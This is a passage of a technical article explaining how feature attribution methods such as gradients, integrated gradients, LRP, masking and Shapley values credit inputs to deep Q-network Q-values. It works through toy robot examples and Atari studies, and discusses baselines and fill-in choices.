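# Feature attribution for deep Q-networks: how input features are credited to Q-values and what the attributions fail to show

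## What a deep Q-network computes and what it means to credit an input

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action an agent could take. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers at DeepMind developed the method on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) applied it to seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) applied it to 49, and the network scored more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

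Feature attribution methods divide an output of a network among the inputs, giving each input a number for its share. People want these numbers because a DQN outputs values without reasons for them. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, count DQN among the methods that leave an agent's behaviour unexplained, which they see as a limit on deployment, especially where safety is at stake. An attribution can be arithmetically correct and still mislead a reader about what drives the agent, often because the reader misunderstands what the network's output is.

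### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment answers with a reward, a single number, and a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A good policy earns a high return, meaning the sum of all later rewards, with distant rewards counting for less:

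G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Atari agents used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away has about 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is a prediction of this return for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The Q-values also define a policy, called the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

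Q-learning is a way to find the Q-values by trial. After each step, from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the step size. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the new state is 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and the stored value moves from 10 to 10.18. The rule is based on the Bellman equation, which holds for the best possible policy and sets the value of an action equal to the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the world is small enough for a table to hold an entry for every state and action, the estimates converge under standard conditions to the values of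 that policy.

No table can hold every possible Atari screen, so a DQN replaces the table with a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes this network as a function from n numbers to m numbers, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of actions. A DQN takes only the state as input and returns the Q-values of all actions in one pass, whereas some earlier designs also took the action as input and needed a separate pass for each one. Because the action is not an input to a DQN, it cannot receive credit. Each action has its own output, so a single state has a separate attribution for each action's Q-value.

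Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Two devices keep training stable. The first is experience replay, in which the agent stores its recent steps (the last million frames, in the Atari work) and trains on small random batches from the store. Consecutive frames are very similar, and the current policy determines what data comes next, so an agent that currently prefers left gathers mostly experience of the left. Sampling randomly from a long memory reduces both effects. The second device is the target network, a frozen copy of the network with weights θ⁻, which supplies the value of the next state. Without it, an update that raises Q(s, a) tends to raise the Q-values of the following state too, and therefore the update's own target. The algorithm refreshes the copy periodically (every 10,000 steps in the experiments of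 van Hasselt and colleagues). The 2013 algorithm had replay but no separate target network, which Mnih and colleagues added in the later paper.

### Predicted value, advantage, action and return

An invented example helps to keep apart some quantities that readers often run together. A robot has two actions, Left and Right. Its network receives two state variables (a state variable is one named input): the battery level b and the goal bearing d, which is negative when the goal lies to the left and positive when it lies to the right. Both range from −1 to 1 and have a mean of 0. The network computes

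Q(Left) = 10 + 4b − d

Q(Right) = 10 + 4b + d

This network is an untrained example, and a real DQN has several layers and a longer formula. With a full battery (b = 1) and the goal somewhat to the right (d = 0.5), the Q-values are 13.5 for Left and 14.5 for Right, so the greedy policy sends the robot right.

The 14.5 is a forecast, and the robot's actual return might be 9 or 16, depending on what it runs into. Forecasts from trained networks are also consistently too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the predictions of trained DQN agents with the discounted rewards they obtained, and found overestimates in all 49 games tested. They proposed a variant, Double DQN, in which the current network picks the best next action and the frozen copy evaluates it. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained Double DQN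 on 57 Atari games and found that its predictions exceeded the achieved returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, in which the 2015 agents had scored zero.

Q-learning tends to overestimate Q-values because its update rule takes the maximum of several estimates. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest is likely to be one that is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that if m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is one third for two actions and about 0.89 for 18, the largest number of actions in an Atari game. An attribution of a Q-value therefore usually divides up a number that is too high, without separating the excess from the rest.

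Overestimation need not change what the agent does, because raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the errors were evidently less uniform, because scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. The Atari Q-values are also on a different scale from the game score. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so a Q-value of 15 does not predict 15 points in the game.

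What matters for a choice is how the actions compare. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, where the value of the state is the return that the agent can expect if it simply follows its policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Under the greedy policy, a state's value equals its highest Q-value, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and the others have negative advantages unless they tie with it. The robot's state has a value of 14.5, and Left has an advantage of −1. The action gap is the Q-value of the chosen action minus that of a named alternative. The gap between the best action and Left is 1.

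Advantages can be tiny compared with the Q-values they come from. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the best and second-best actions in the game Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15, so the best two actions have nearly the same Q-value. The gap can also widen suddenly. In a Pong rally examined by Mnih and colleagues, all actions had values around 0.7 while the ball was on its way to the agent's side. A moment later, when the agent could reach the ball only by moving up, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" dropped to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing a point.

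Wang and colleagues built a network with two internal branches, one for the value of the state and one for the advantages, whose outputs it combines into ordinary Q-values. They then drew a saliency map (a heat map of attributions over an image) for each branch at two moments of the driving game Enduro. The map for the value branch highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The map for the advantage branch was nearly blank while the road ahead was clear, and highlighted the car in front once there was one to avoid. The maps come from the same network and the same frames, but they differ because they concern different quantities. Two frames from one game only illustrate this difference, and the maps alone do not establish that the highlighted car changed the steering.

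The action carries less information than the Q-values. A greedy action shows which Q-value was highest but not by how much, so the robot turns right whether the gap is 1 or 0.001. Some actions don't reflect the ranking at all, because DQN agents explore with an ε-greedy rule, acting at random with probability ε and choosing the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 during training and set it to 0.05 for the final evaluation, so about one in twenty decisions in that evaluation was made at random and can't be explained by any input.

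### Attribution, target and baseline

An attribution is a number that credits one input with part of some quantity, called the target. The target can be a Q-value, a difference of Q-values, an action probability or a return, and the analyst must choose it before calculating the attribution. The word has a different meaning in "target network", where it refers to the number that training tries to match.

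Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the choice with a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is equally long. The direction on the sign therefore determines the turn but doesn't affect the length of the trip. The printed distance doesn't affect the turn, but an observer could use it to predict how far the car still has to go. Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour explanations, which divide the probability of an action, from outcome explanations, which concern the return the agent's behaviour produces, and prediction explanations, which concern an estimate of that return. The distinction is easy to miss in a DQN because its Q-values are predictions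 that the agent also acts on.

Crediting an input also requires a baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures the effect of a variable. In the scheme that Beechey and colleagues use, the credits of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output when every input is known and the output when none is. For the robot, a natural baseline is the average state, b = 0 and d = 0, where both Q-values are 10. The credits for Q(Right) then add up to 4.5, which is 14.5 minus 10. An engineer whose robots always leave the dock fully charged might prefer a baseline of b = 1 and d = 0, where Q(Right) is 14. The credits then add up to only 0.5, and the battery receives none of it because its value is the same as in the baseline. The network and the state are the same in both cases, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline. Not every method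 makes its credits add up in this way; the formulas differ in how they vary the inputs and in what they hold fixed.

An attribution for one state, such as b = 1 and d = 0.5, is a local explanation. A global explanation summarises a variable's importance over many states, usually by averaging the local ones in some way. An operator asking why the robot turned right a minute ago needs a local explanation. An engineer deciding whether the robot could do without its battery sensor would look for a global one, though it is far from obvious that ranking variables by credit answers that question.

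The kind of input also varies between applications. The robot's two inputs, battery and bearing, are named variables, so a person can read their credits directly. The Atari networks take pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. This gives 28,224 inputs, none with a fixed meaning. A pixel may be part of the ball in one state and empty background in the next, and the same ball can appear in the input four times, once per frame. A person therefore has to translate the heat map into objects, such as "the car" or "the horizon", before it explains anything, and the attribution calculation does not check that judgement. Averaging a pixel's credit over states is also hard to interpret, because the average describes a place on the screen and objects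 move across it. Named variables avoid these problems, but someone has to choose them in advance, and credits for battery and bearing cannot show that the robot also needed information about the stairs.

Even with only two named variables, people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about which variable deserves the credit. In the state b = 1, d = 0.5, the robot's network gives Right a Q-value of 14.5 and Left 13.5, so the robot goes right. One person might credit the battery, because it has the larger coefficient and Q(Right) would be far lower without the charge. Another might credit the bearing, because the two Q-values would be swapped if the goal were at −0.5, and the robot would go left.

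## How credit is calculated: gradients, masking and Shapley values

Three main families of methods calculate how much credit inputs such as the robot's battery and bearing deserve. Gradient methods measure how steeply a Q-value changes when an input changes slightly. Masking methods remove an input and record the change in the Q-value. Shapley values average the effect of revealing an input over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. In the state b = 1, d = 0.5, all three can credit the battery with 4 and the bearing with 0.5 of Q(Right), because Q(Right) = 10 + 4b + d is a plain sum. The methods often disagree on a trained DQN, which is not a plain sum.

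### Gradients

The gradient of a Q-value with respect to an input is a slope: the change in the Q-value per unit of change in that input, for very small changes, with the other inputs held fixed. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive it for DQNs by approximating the network near a state s₀ with a straight-line formula:

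Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + c, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The vector w holds one slope per input. For Q(Right), the slopes are 4 for the battery and 1 for the bearing in every state. For a screen image, the slopes form a heat map in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the Q-value most. The calculation takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network gives the slopes of one Q-value with respect to all the inputs.

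A slope is not yet a share of the Q-value. The battery's slope is 4 whether the battery is full or half empty, and it would be 0.08 if the network took the charge in percentage points instead. Gradient times input is a common remedy:

credit of input i = xᵢ × ∂Q/∂xᵢ

This gives the battery 1 × 4 = 4 and the bearing 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The credits add up to 4.5, the full difference from the zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of attribution formulas, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that in general the credits add up this way only for linear functions.

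The trouble with slopes starts with the units inside the network. Most DQNs use the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-unit example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose that x is the robot's battery charge, measured in multiples of what its trip requires, and that f is the part of a Q-value that depends on the charge. As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat because leftover charge earns nothing. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the charge no credit, even though emptying the battery would reduce f from 1 to 0. A zero gradient means that small changes to a variable have no effect in this state, but the network may still depend heavily on that variable.

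SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the input, which makes heat maps less speckled but does not necessarily credit features that the plain gradient misses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a layer inside the agent's network, with 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1. Noise of that size would leave the robot's charge uncredited, because the bend at x = 1 is ten standard deviations from x = 2. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed slopes is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Many implementations average absolute slopes instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed network.

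Sundararajan and colleagues' own solution, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. With x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the credit of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂Q(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average slope along a straight line between them. In the charge example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from x = 0 to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. For Q(Right), the slopes are constant, so the credits are again 4 and 0.5.

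The exact credits always add up to Q(x) − Q(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at 20 to 300 points, so the sum is only approximately right. Comparing the sum with Q(x) − Q(x′) is a simple test of whether the program used enough points. The credits also stay the same when the units of an input change, provided that the network and baseline change to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property, affine scale invariance, among the method's axioms.

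Completeness requires the credits to add up to the change in output, but it doesn't determine how to divide them among the inputs. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, the straight-line path gives each input ½. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. Both paths account for the full change of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it, although the path is not part of the network and the robot never follows it.

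Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works differently, by passing credit backwards through the network according to a fixed rule. The output unit starts with the entire Q-value as its "relevance". Each unit then hands its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and k ranges over all the units that feed unit j. Relevance is conserved from layer to layer, so the inputs' credits add up to the Q-value rather than to its difference from a baseline. In the robot's network, the battery contributes 4, the bearing 0.5 and the constant 10. The rule as written leaves out the constant, so the battery gets 14.5 × 4/4.5, or about 12.9, and the bearing gets about 1.6. If the constant is given its own share, the battery gets 4 and the bearing 0.5.

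Researchers disagree about whether LRP depends on wiring that has no effect on a network's outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argue that LRP can give different credits to two networks that compute the same function, because it replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes. Ordinary gradients do not depend on the wiring because they obey the chain rule, which these ratios generally do not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim, but Sarpong and Commey's comparison is more favorable to the standard rules, at least for certain architectures. An analyst who uses LRP on a DQN should therefore report exactly which rule they used.

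### Masking

Masking needs no slopes. The analyst replaces part of the input, runs the network again and subtracts:

credit of part p = Q(s, a) − Q(s without p, a)

If "without" means setting the variable to 0, removing the battery lowers Q(Right) from 14.5 to 10.5 and removing the bearing lowers it to 14, so the credits are again 4 and 0.5. Because setting a variable to 0 can be a large change, the variable can receive credit even where the function is flat and the gradient is 0. In the charge example, replacing x = 2 with x = 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so the charge receives a credit of 1.

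Masking one input at a time fails when inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose the robot carries two batteries, either of which holds enough charge for the trip, so that the relevant part of the Q-value is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with both charges at 1. Removing either battery changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, even though removing both would lower the value by 1. The opposite error occurs with the product x₁x₂, where removing either input lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the credits add up to 2.

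Images raise the additional problem of what to put in place of the missing part. The oldest version, occlusion, slides a grey square over the picture and records the change at each position. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that a grey square adds information of its own, namely a new colour and new edges. A network might mistake the square for an object. They chose to blur a small region of the frame instead:

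Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the frame, and A is a blurred copy of the whole frame. M is a mask that peaks at the point (i, j) and fades out smoothly around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting frame is blurred near (i, j) and sharp everywhere else. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position uncertain without removing the ball.

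The agents in their study were not DQNs. They were actor-critic agents, whose network has one set of outputs for choosing actions and another for estimating the value of the state. The saliency score for the action outputs π was

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I′ is the blurred frame and π is the vector of action scores before their conversion into probabilities. The score for the value output has the same form. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which for their 80-by-80 frames means 256 blurs per map instead of 6,400. The method carries over to DQNs easily, since the Q-values can take the place of π. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares several masking methods on an agent's Q-values in this way. One of them, SARFA, scores a change by how specific it is to the chosen action.

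The squared score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the Q-value. Squaring also exaggerates differences. If the robot's credits of 4 and 0.5 went through the same formula, the scores would be 8 and 0.125, and the battery would appear 64 times as important as the bearing instead of 8 times. Blurring doesn't change the interior of a large area of uniform colour, so the interior scores zero even if the network depends on that colour.

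RISE, which the 2021 benchmark also includes, hides many random parts of the image at once and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. For the robot, with each variable hidden half the time and replaced by 0, the battery scores (14 + 14.5)/2 = 14.25 and the bearing (10.5 + 14.5)/2 = 12.5. These scores are average Q-values, not shares of a single Q-value, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. RISE does detect the influence of the two interchangeable batteries, because some masks hide both, and the average output is therefore 1 when a given battery is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden.

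Iyer and colleagues moved from pixels to whole objects, because pixel maps gave people only a vague idea of where the network was "looking". A program searches the frame for known shapes, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, and paints over one object at a time with the background colour. The credit of an object o is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the state without the object. Iyer and colleagues read a positive w as a "good" object, one that brings future reward, and a negative w as a "bad" one. They put the cost at 2k runs of the network for k objects, although k + 1 would do, since the unaltered frame is the same each time. The sign has a narrower meaning than "good" and "bad" suggest. It gives the direction in which one action's predicted return moves when the object disappears from the picture, and the same ghost could have different signs for Left and for Right. The method also depends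 on someone supplying the shapes, so an object that nobody listed can't get any credit.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise a more basic objection to all these edits in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. A game draws its screen from an underlying state that includes positions, lives and a score. Painting over pixels changes the screen but not that state, and may produce an image the game could never draw. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its output for them may not mean much. If painting over the ball causes a large change in Q, the change could reflect either the network's dependence on the ball or the unfamiliarity of the edited image.

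*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents that had to reach a target sometimes mistook the blurred patch for it. The map then highlighted a location that was important only because of the blur.

### Shapley values

Shapley values account for interactions between inputs by removing the inputs in every combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. A game consists of a set of players and a number v(C) for every coalition C, the payoff its members would obtain on their own.

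Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it and no party can pass it alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the party that joins second always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, despite the difference in seats.

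For a DQN, the players are the inputs, and v(C) is the Q-value when only the inputs in C are visible. A network can't run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to replace the hidden ones with baseline values. With zeros as the baseline, the robot's game for Q(Right) in the state b = 1, d = 0.5 is as follows.

| Visible inputs | Coalition value v |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| b | 14 |
| d | 10.5 |
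| b and d | 14.5 |

There are two orders. If the battery comes first, it raises the value from 10 to 14. If it comes second, it raises the value from 10.5 to 14.5. Both steps are 4, so its Shapley value is 4. The bearing adds 0.5 in either order. For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain input i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of C come before i. With the two batteries, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of ½, whereas one-at-a-time masking gave both zero.

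Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms. For a Q-value they are:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between the Q-value with all inputs visible and the Q-value with none visible.
- Linearity: if a target is a weighted sum of two outputs, each input's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for those outputs. Credits for Q(Right) − Q(Left) are therefore the differences of the separate credits.
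- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal credit.
- Nullity: an input that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Dividing the total equally among all inputs, which would give the robot's battery and bearing 2.25 each, satisfies those three properties but violates nullity because it credits even inputs that have no effect.

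The Shapley axioms determine each feature's credit once the coalition values are given, but they do not specify how to compute those values. Two analysts who fill in missing inputs differently are working from different coalition values, so both can satisfy every axiom and still assign different credit to the features for the same Q-value.

The axioms are also not the only reasonable ones. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂), for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. The function could represent a return limited by the scarcer of two supplies. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the scarcer supply all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each supply ½, because neither is useful without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result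 over the other is "somewhat subjective". The table compares the credits for this function and three earlier ones, always with a baseline of zero.

| Output and input values | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Masking one at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4b + d at (1, 0.5) | 4 and 0.5 | 4 and 0.5 | 4 and 0.5 | 4 and 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
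| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

The computing time for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs, because n inputs form 2ⁿ coalitions. The robot's inputs form 4, and 20 variables form about a million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 variables. For the 28,224 pixel inputs of an Atari DQN, the number of coalitions has 8,497 digits. Shapley values can instead be estimated by sampling random orders of the inputs and averaging each input's contributions. The estimate is right on average, and its variance halves when the number of sampled orders doubles. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains a separate model to predict the credits.

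The best-known approximations come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who gave the framework the name SHAP. Their KernelSHAP method turns the problem into a regression. It draws a sample of coalitions, calculates v for each of them, and then fits the formula

v(C) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the inputs i in C

by weighted least squares. The fit must match v exactly for the empty coalition and for the full one. A coalition of size k, between those extremes, has the weight

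(n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)]

where "n choose k" is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten inputs, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, a ratio of 70. Very small and nearly complete coalitions count for most because they show an input's effect almost alone or almost last. If the regression uses every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample, they are estimates that vary from one run to the next.

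KernelSHAP treats the network as a black box, so an analyst can apply it to any one of a DQN's Q-value outputs without changes. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume independent features and a linear model. Independence justifies filling in the hidden inputs without looking at the visible ones, and linearity justifies filling them in from a single average input instead of averaging the network's output over many inputs. State variables such as position and speed are seldom independent, and a DQN isn't linear.

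DeepSHAP is faster than black-box methods but needs access to the network's internals. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. DeepLIFT divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, then passes these multipliers back through the network much as backpropagation passes back gradients. DeepSHAP needs one backward pass per baseline and averages the results over several baselines.

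DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values, even for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, where Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact. Most DQNs would fall into this group. A single unit, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows the error when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is all zeros. The coalition values are 0 for no inputs, 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 2 for both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. In DeepLIFT's calculation, the ReLU's input rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output rises by 2, so the multiplier is ⅔. The credits are then 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33 and 1 × ⅔ ≈ 0.67. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the total would not reveal the difference. For a DQN with a handful of named variables, it makes sense to calculate the exact values for some states and compare them with DeepSHAP's.

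### Choosing a baseline

For Q(Right), each credit is the variable's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The table shows these credits for four baselines, with the same network and state (b = 1, d = 0.5).

| Baseline | Q(Right) at the baseline | Credit of b | Credit of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, d = 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| b = 0.5, d = −0.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 1 |
| b = 1, d = −1 | 13 | 0 | 1.5 |
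| b = −1, d = 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 | 0 |

The battery's credit ranges from 0 to 8, and the variable with the most credit changes from row to row, though none of the rows contains an error. The last row compares the robot with an otherwise identical robot whose battery is empty. This comparison is sensible for an engineer studying power failures but would be a poor choice for explaining a turn.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is near zero, so that the credits can be read as shares of the output itself. In image recognition, a black picture often meets this condition. The advice is hard to apply to Q-values. The robot's Q(Right) never falls below 5 within the allowed ranges, so no state has an output near zero. In a game with both rewards and penalties, a Q-value of zero is still a prediction, and the state that produces it may be far from neutral.

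A black baseline has a particular disadvantage in Atari games. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a pixel that is already black receives exactly zero credit. The gaps in Breakout's brick wall are black, so their pixels get no credit even if the network's prediction depends on the gaps.

The 2019 study of domain randomisation found spurious highlights both when it used a black baseline for integrated gradients and when it masked with blur. Replacing both with an average frame, calculated from many runs of the agent, improved the maps in the study's examples. The average frame roughly represents what the agent would expect to see, but the agent could never encounter it, because anything that moves appears as a faint smear along all the places it has been.

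An analyst can also use many real states as baselines and average the credits. For a nonlinear network, this can give a different result from using the average state as the baseline. In the earlier example, the charge is x = 2 and the function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Suppose that half of the baseline states have x = 0 and half have x = 2. The charge gets a credit of 1 against the first half and 0 against the second, so its average credit is ½. The average state has x = 1, where the function has already reached its maximum, so the credit against it is 0. If an analyst writes only that the baseline was "the mean", the reader cannot tell which calculation they used.

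### Marginal and conditional fill-in

With a set of reference states in place of a single baseline, there is one more choice to make: whether the values that replace the hidden variables should fit the visible ones. Marginal fill-in draws them regardless of what is visible. Conditional fill-in draws them only from states that match the visible values. With X for a randomly drawn state, and x_C for the visible values, the two versions of the coalition value are

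marginal: v(C) = E[Q(x_C, X_hidden)]

conditional: v(C) = E[Q(X) given that X_C = x_C]

Marginal fill-in is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional fill-in "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the set of inputs that can really occur. These labels are not always reliable, so it is safest to check the formula. For example, *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) pairs the labels with the methods one way in its abstract and the other way in its equations.

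The two rules give the same result when all the variables are independent, but they can give very different results when one variable duplicates another. Suppose a network calculates Q = 4x₁ and ignores a second input, x₂, which always equals x₁. The second input might be a backup sensor's reading of the same charge. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the current state.

| Visible inputs | v with marginal fill-in | v with conditional fill-in |
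|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 4 |

The two fill-in rules give different Q-values only when x₂ is visible and x₁ is hidden. Marginal fill-in draws x₁ from its whole range, so the average Q-value is 0. Under conditional fill-in, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the Q-value is 4. Applying the Shapley formula to each column gives x₁ a credit of 4 and x₂ a credit of 0 with marginal fill-in, and gives each feature a credit of 2 with conditional fill-in.

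The argument for marginal fill-in is that the network ignores x₂. Disconnecting the backup sensor would not change any Q-value, but a credit of 2 suggests that it would. Beechey and colleagues count it in favour of the marginal rule that a variable the model never uses always gets zero credit. Sarpong and Commey report a similar argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the marginal rule for almost all purposes because using conditional values confuses association with causation.

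The argument for conditional fill-in is that marginal fill-in evaluates the network on states that can't exist. To calculate v for x₁ alone, it combines x₁ = 1 with other values of x₂, such as −1, which the sensors never produce together. This does no harm here, because the network's output doesn't depend on x₂. But x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training state, so training can't distinguish Q = 4x₁ from Q = 14x₁ − 10x₂, which gives the same Q-value in every state the robot can be in. Marginal fill-in gives the second network's inputs credits of 14 and −10, which depend entirely on how the network behaves in impossible states. Conditional fill-in gives 2 and 2 for both networks. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whose position Sarpong and Commey also summarise, object to marginal values for this reason, as they can produce implausibly large credits when variables are highly correlated.

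The disagreement is partly about what the credits are for. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed or sent false readings needs to know how the network treats mismatched inputs, and the marginal credits of 14 and −10 would be a useful warning. Conditional credits are better for someone who wants to know what information the Q-value reflects in normal operation. Neither kind serves both purposes, because conditional credits for a variable do not show that the network reads it, and marginal credits may describe behaviour that never occurs.

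The same choice arises for masking, with a different result. If the analyst hides x₁ alone and fills it in conditional on x₂, x₂ determines its value and the Q-value stays at 4. Hiding x₂ alone also changes nothing. Both variables therefore receive zero credit, although together they account for the whole Q-value.

The marginal rule is usually more practical because it needs only a collection of recorded states to draw from, while the conditional rule requires knowing which values occur together. Li and colleagues note that, in reinforcement learning, marginal fill-in is simple but can break physical constraints between the variables, such as those of a robot's joints, whereas conditional distributions are hard to model when there are many variables. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) examined earlier studies in which researchers had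 applied the SHAP software package to reinforcement learning agents. The package offered only marginal approximations, so those researchers had assumed independent state variables, often without saying so.

Conditional fill-in has a further complication in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own behaviour determines which states occur together. For a Q-value, Beechey and colleagues define the conditional coalition value as

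v(C) = Σ p(s′ given s_C) Q(s′, a)

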